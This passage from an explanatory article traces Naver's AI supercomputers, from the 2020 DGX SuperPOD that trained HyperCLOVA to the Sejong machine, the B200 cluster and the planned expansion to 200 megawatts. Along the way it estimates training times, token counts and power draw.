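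Naver does not seem to have published this model's test results, its training time, or the number of GPUs and tokens used to train it. The closest information on training time is in VentureBeat's *Naver's large language model is powering shopping recommendations*, an interview with the Naver executive Nako Sung, which reports that HyperCLOVA took "months" to train on two terabytes of Korean text, on a cluster of 140 servers. Two terabytes is about the size of 560 billion tokens, but it is unclear whether the months refer to the 204B model or to the whole family.

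At the speed of the 82B run, the 204B model would have needed about 33 days for 150 billion tokens, 67 days for 300 billion and 124 days for 560 billion. Any of these would fit into the roughly seven months between the machine's start and the announcement, so the dates don't show how much text Naver trained the model on. It is also unclear how much Naver used the model. Ha's article names only the 39B and 82B versions as already running in search and shopping. Naver kept the large model, though. Aju Daily reported that Naver would refine a language model of more than 200 billion parameters in a later project with Samsung to develop AI chips.

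### The Japanese model

Naver had planned a Japanese model from the start, as Lee reported in October 2020. A month later it announced one with LINE, a Tokyo messaging app company that had begun as a Naver subsidiary. According to *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology* (2023), the plan was for more than 175 billion parameters, over 10 billion pages of Japanese text and a supercomputer of more than 700 petaflops. That speed matches Naver's machine, and Kang reported in September 2021 that Naver was using the same supercomputer to develop the Japanese model. LINE (2021) had named the model HyperCLOVA that July and demonstrated a version still in development.

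The fullest account is *All We Need Is Prompting on a Pre-trained Japanese Large Language Model*, by the LINE engineer Sato (2021). LINE had collected 500 billion tokens, or 1.8 terabytes, of text for an 82-billion-parameter model. The text came from web pages gathered for LINE's search service and from text it had bought. Naver's original plan had mentioned text from messaging services, but LINE used no messages from its users.

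Sato reported tests of Japanese models with 6.7, 13 and 39 billion parameters. Five people talked with each model and judged its replies. In free conversation, they found 65% of the 6.7B model's replies natural, 40% of the 13B model's and 92% of the 39B model's. The 13B model was also worse than the 6.7B model at following changes of topic, so a larger model did not always converse better. On a reading comprehension test, the 39B model answered 85.0% of questions correctly after seeing two examples, compared with 86.7% for a smaller model trained for such tasks.

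Sato's slides listed a 204B model for 2022, but there is no sign that LINE released one. *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology* still lists the largest models as a 39B Japanese-only model and an 82B multilingual model that includes Japanese. The training time for the Japanese models and the number of Naver's GPUs they used are not public.

### What Naver built with HyperCLOVA

Naver first used HyperCLOVA on 6 May 2021, in its search engine, to correct typing errors and suggest search terms. In Naver's online shop, the model condensed customers' reviews into one line, recommended products and wrote titles for sales events. Kim and colleagues asked nine people to compare the model's event titles with titles written by human experts. The judges preferred HyperCLOVA's in 33% of cases and the experts' in 31%, and called the rest a tie. By March 2022, according to Naver, the model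 was generating over 90% of the slogans for seasonal promotions.

The company also used the model in CLOVA CareCall, an automated telephone service, to talk with elderly people living alone. The city of Seongnam had used CareCall since March 2020, before HyperCLOVA existed, to check on people at risk of COVID-19, so the earliest version must have run on other software.

Outside developers got access to HyperCLOVA through CLOVA Studio, a tool for building applications by writing instructions and examples instead of code. Naver's product designers had tried the tool first. Kim and colleagues report that designers with no programming skills could make a working prototype within a few hours, because one large model could do many tasks without separate training for each.

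## Where did the machine stand, and what replaced it?

Naver has published the number of servers in its 2020 SuperPOD and the month they started running, but no known Korean or English source names the building that housed them. Kang, writing shortly before the machine's first anniversary, did not say where it was.

The SuperPOD cannot have first stood in Naver's data centre in the city of Sejong, which opened on 8 November 2023, three years after the machine began operating. It is easy to assume otherwise because NAVER Cloud's *Data centers* (2026) mentions the company's first SuperPOD under a heading about the Sejong site, but does not give the machine's location.

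### Chuncheon or rented space?

The SuperPOD most likely stood in Chuncheon, north-east of Seoul, at the only data centre Naver owned in 2020. Lee reported in *'First, Largest, Eco-friendly'... Why Naver Chuncheon Data Center Is Gaining Attention* that Naver's chief executive had presented the company's digital plans there in July 2020, three months before the SuperPOD started. Naver was already investing 650 billion won in a second centre, in Sejong.

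Chuncheon had enough electricity for the SuperPOD. According to Naver, the Sejong site can supply up to 270 megawatts, 6.75 times as much as Chuncheon, which implies 40 megawatts for Chuncheon. The SuperPOD's 140 servers would have drawn at most 0.91 megawatts, about 2% of that. At the Sejong opening, Naver's chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, said Chuncheon had given the company a head start and attributed the launch of HyperCLOVA X to early investment. Those remarks are consistent with a supercomputer in Chuncheon, but Choi did not mention one.

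Naver could also have rented space. Park's *NAVER DAN 2025 Report*, an outside engineer's account of a Naver conference, lists Pyeongchon and Pangyo, both near Seoul, among the sites of Naver's large data-storage clusters. NAVER Cloud counts only Chuncheon and Sejong as its own data centres, so the other two are presumably rented. The report describes storage in 2025, not GPUs in 2020, so it suggests only that Naver is willing to put large systems in other companies' buildings, and the SuperPOD's location remains uncertain.

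### The Sejong supercomputer

A week after opening the new data centre, Naver announced that it housed a supercomputer, also named Sejong after both the city and the king. The machine has 2,240 A100 GPUs, equivalent to 280 servers, and 3.6 petabytes of storage. According to NVIDIA, its own SuperPOD, Selene, had the same number of A100s in 2020 and 7 petabytes of storage. Naver reached that number of GPUs three years later, when NVIDIA was already selling the A100's successor, the H100.

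Sejong ranked 22nd in the world on the Linpack test in November 2023. The University of Florida's machine had ranked 22nd in June 2021 with half as many servers and about half the score.

Sejong's peak speed on ordinary, dense 16-bit calculations is 699 petaflops, which matches the speed Naver advertised for its 2020 machine on sparse calculations.

NAVER also lists a network bandwidth of 22 terabits per second for Sejong, but doesn't specify which part of the network this covers. If each GPU had a 200-gigabit link, as in NVIDIA's A100 design, the links would total 448 terabits per second, so the published figure probably describes something smaller, such as the connection to storage.

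### What happened to the 140 servers?

The 2020 machine was still training models almost two years after it started. In September 2022, CLOVA (2022) wrote in the present tense that it used a DGX SuperPOD for HyperCLOVA. It described the machine as modular, apparently built from groups of 20 DGX A100s, the block size in NVIDIA's design. Researchers shared the GPUs through NSML, Naver's in-house software for running AI experiments. Everyone could run small experiments, while for large ones project managers divided a budget of computing time among their staff. NSML put time limits on experiments and could restart them automatically, so nobody held a large block of GPUs indefinitely.

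Naver may have moved these servers into the Sejong supercomputer. NAVER called Sejong "twice the size of its predecessors", and 280 servers is exactly twice 140, so Naver could have combined the old servers with 140 new ones. The design allowed this, since NVIDIA said a customer could extend a 140-server SuperPOD to hundreds of servers. But servers in a training cluster need short, fast connections, which in practice means putting them in the same building, so Naver would have had to shut the machine down, move it to Sejong and rewire it.

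Naver's descriptions make this unlikely. In the same release, the company presented Sejong as the latest addition to the supercomputers it had operated since 2020. A week earlier, Naver Cloud's chief executive, Kim Yu-won, had called it the only company in Korea with "a massive cluster of supercomputers". In an undated article on Futurium, Naver Cloud wrote that it owned several supercomputers capable of training models with more than 100 billion parameters. The plural would be odd if Naver had just merged its old machine into the new one. "Predecessors" is also plural, which could mean Naver had more than one earlier machine or could be a loose translation.

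A later figure also suggests that the two machines stayed separate. Naver said in January 2026 that its main A100 infrastructure had 2,048 GPUs, according to DigitalToday. That is 91% of Sejong's 2,240, and Naver had used the same share of the 2020 machine to train HyperCLOVA. The 2,048 GPUs were therefore probably all in Sejong, with a few servers left over as before. The word "main" implies that Naver had other A100s elsewhere, which may or may not have included those from 2020.

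By then, the 2020 SuperPOD may no longer have been a separate machine, even if all its servers were still running. Park reports that Naver used to assign particular servers to each team, which left some GPUs idle while other teams waited. Naver has since pooled its GPUs, including A100s and H100s. The pool's software starts a training job only when enough GPUs are free to run all of it, and when possible places the job on servers connected to the same network switch. Older GPUs in such a pool can still run smaller experiments or finished models.

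Naver most likely kept the 140 servers as a separate machine until at least late 2023. It may then have added them to the pool or retired them, but no known source records either.

### What trained HyperCLOVA X?

Naver launched HyperCLOVA X before it officially opened the Sejong data centre, so it must have trained the first version before the opening. The 2020 SuperPOD is an obvious candidate for that training, but Naver may also have used other GPUs, or the Sejong supercomputer if it was already running. Naver's technical reports on the model family do not establish which hardware it used.

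Naver Cloud's 2024 *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* describes a larger and a smaller model but does not give their parameter counts, the number of training tokens, or the type or number of GPUs, so outsiders cannot calculate how much computing the training took. The training used bf16, a 16-bit number format, but the A100 and later NVIDIA chips all support it in hardware, so this does not show whether Naver used its A100 machines or something newer. It also used "3D parallelism", which combines ways of dividing the work that already existed when Naver trained HyperCLOVA.

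HyperCLOVA X has an indirect link to the 2020 machine. The team used software called NSML to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, and for details of NSML it refers readers to CLOVA's 2022 article, which names the SuperPOD. But NSML can manage many different servers, so the reference does not show which ones the team used in 2023 or 2024.

*HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025) was the family's first model built to reason step by step. The team trained it on 6 trillion tokens, then on another trillion of more specialized text, for a total nearly 50 times the 150 billion tokens in the 2021 run. The team again withheld the model's size and described its equipment only as a large GPU cluster.

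A chart in *HyperCLOVA X THINK* compares the compute used to train several companies' models, measured in A100 hours and assuming that every GPU achieves 50% of its peak speed. The A100 hour serves as a common unit for models trained on different equipment, so the chart does not show which GPUs Naver used or that its own training reached 50%.

*HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes a model that handles both text and images. This time, the team disclosed the model's size, 32 billion parameters, and the 6 trillion tokens used in the first of four training stages, but again did not name the GPUs. The team reports that limiting image resolution cut training GPU hours by about 53%, but does not give the total.

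Those two disclosed numbers imply that the first stage took about 1.15 × 10^24 operations, assuming six per parameter per token. That is nearly 16 times as many as the 82B HyperCLOVA run. At the 64 petaflops that Naver achieved in 2021, the 2020 SuperPOD would have needed about seven months. With 2,048 A100s at 40% utilisation, the same work would take about 52 days. Naver could have trained the model on the old machine, but had little reason to if the larger one was available.

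Naver also used servers other than NVIDIA's DGX. Dell's undated customer story, *NAVER Cloud advances Sovereign AI with a focus on socio-cultural relevance*, presents Dell servers with NVIDIA network switches as the foundation for HyperCLOVA X and quotes Naver Cloud's chief information officer on using Dell's technology to train models. Dell had an interest in emphasizing its part, and the story does not specify which models, but it is still a good reason not to assume that HyperCLOVA X was trained on a SuperPOD.

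In June 2026, NAVER Cloud announced that it was developing HyperCLOVA X with NVIDIA on 4,224 B200 GPUs. It said the work covered everything from preparing data to training and optimization.

### The B200 cluster

Naver had announced on 8 January 2026 that this cluster was complete and had 4,000 GPUs. That figure may have been rounded, or Naver may have added more GPUs by June. The B200 belongs to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, two generations after the A100.

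According to Naver's simulations, training a 72-billion-parameter model would take about 18 months on 2,048 A100s and 1.5 months on the new cluster. The Asia Business Daily's *Team Naver Builds 4,000 Blackwell GPUs* adds that real training times may vary, and misprints the model's size as 7.2 billion. The claimed 12-fold speed-up can be checked against the chips' specifications. NVIDIA rates the B200 at about 2.25 petaflops for dense 16-bit calculations.

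| | A100s | B200s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | 2,048 | 4,000 | 2.0 |
| Dense 16-bit peak per GPU (petaflops) | 0.312 | 2.25 | 7.2 |
| Dense 16-bit peak of all GPUs (petaflops) | 639 | 9,000 | 14.1 |
| Naver's estimate for the 72B model (months) | 18 | 1.5 | 12 |

Naver's estimate is therefore plausible, at about 85% of the improvement in peak speed, or 81% with 4,224 GPUs. Some loss is normal, because faster chips spend a larger share of their time waiting for data unless memory and networks speed up equally. The B200 can also calculate with 8-bit numbers at twice its 16-bit speed, which the A100 cannot do for this kind of training. Naver probably assumed 16-bit training on both clusters, because a 12-fold speedup would be disappointing if the new one used 8 bits.

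The starting figure of 18 months is harder to interpret, because Naver did not say how much text the model would learn from. The number of tokens can be estimated as follows:

- 2,048 A100s × 312 teraflops = 639 petaflops at peak
- 18 months = about 47 million seconds
- 639 petaflops × 47 million seconds = about 3.0 × 10^25 operations
- 6 × 72 billion parameters = 4.3 × 10^11 operations per token
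- 3.0 × 10^25 ÷ 4.3 × 10^11 = about 70 trillion tokens at full peak speed

The realistic number depends on utilisation.

| Assumed utilisation | Basis | Tokens in 18 months (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Naver's 82B run in 2021 | 14 |
| 34% | NVIDIA's Megatron-LM tests in 2021 | 24 |
| 50% | The assumption in *HyperCLOVA X THINK* | 35 |

All three totals are at least twice the 7 trillion tokens in THINK's first two stages. They are closer to the totals that *HyperCLOVA X THINK* cites for large foreign models, 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3 and 18 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Naver may have had a similar amount in mind, or it may have included images, video and speech, since it planned to use the cluster for a model that handles all of them. The formula also assumes that the model uses all 72 billion parameters for every token. Some newer models use only a fraction of theirs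 for each token, and the same computing would train such a model on more text.

If the new cluster is 12 times as fast as 2,048 A100s, it is about 24 times as fast as the 1,024 A100s in the 2020 SuperPOD that trained HyperCLOVA, assuming similar utilisation on both sets of A100s. The 82B training run, which took 13.4 days in 2021, would take about 13.4 hours on the new cluster.

### From one megawatt to 200

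On 7 June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that Naver would expand its AI infrastructure using NVIDIA's DSX platform, a design for whole AI data centres, starting with a 55-megawatt first stage at Sejong. In July, NVIDIA (2026) announced a plan to increase this to 200 megawatts by 2028 and said that Naver intended to reach 1 gigawatt eventually.

Including cooling and other overheads, the 2020 SuperPOD would have drawn at most about 1 megawatt at the efficiency NAVER Cloud reports for its data centres today. The planned stages would therefore draw about 55, 200 and 1,000 times as much power, and the increase in computing would be larger still because newer chips do more work per watt. Two hundred megawatts would use about three-quarters of the 270 megawatts Naver originally planned for the Sejong site. A gigawatt would need a much larger supply there, or more sites.

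The funding was not yet secure when the companies announced the plan. NVIDIA intended to invest $1 billion in Naver, on the condition that Naver secure at least $9 billion in committed financing from other sources. The investment firm Brookfield had signed a non-binding outline for up to $9 billion, and Naver was to pay the rest. Together, the two partners' contributions would exceed Naver's 2025 revenue of $8.18 billion. Naver bought the 2020 machine for its own research, but it plans to rent much of the new capacity to companies and government bodies in Korea and abroad.

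Korea's highest entry on the June 2026 TOP500 list belongs to another operator, NHN Cloud. Its B200 machine ranks 20th in the world with 137.4 petaflops. The machine is part of a government-funded installation of 7,656 B200 GPUs in Seoul, according to DigitalToday, and the government decides who can use it. In August an NHN Cloud director told The Asia Business Daily that the companies competing to build Korea's national AI model, including LG AI Research, were about to start using the site.

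NHN Cloud's machine is eight to ten times as fast on Linpack as Naver's 2020 SuperPOD, which had an estimated speed of 14 to 17 petaflops. On dense 16-bit calculations, its 4,080 GPUs have a peak of about 9,200 petaflops, 26 times that of the SuperPOD. The 16-bit gap is wider because NVIDIA has improved its chips much more for AI than for the 64-bit arithmetic that Linpack measures. No Linpack score is known for Naver's B200 cluster, but 4,224 B200s would reach about 142 petaflops at NHN Cloud's speed per GPU.
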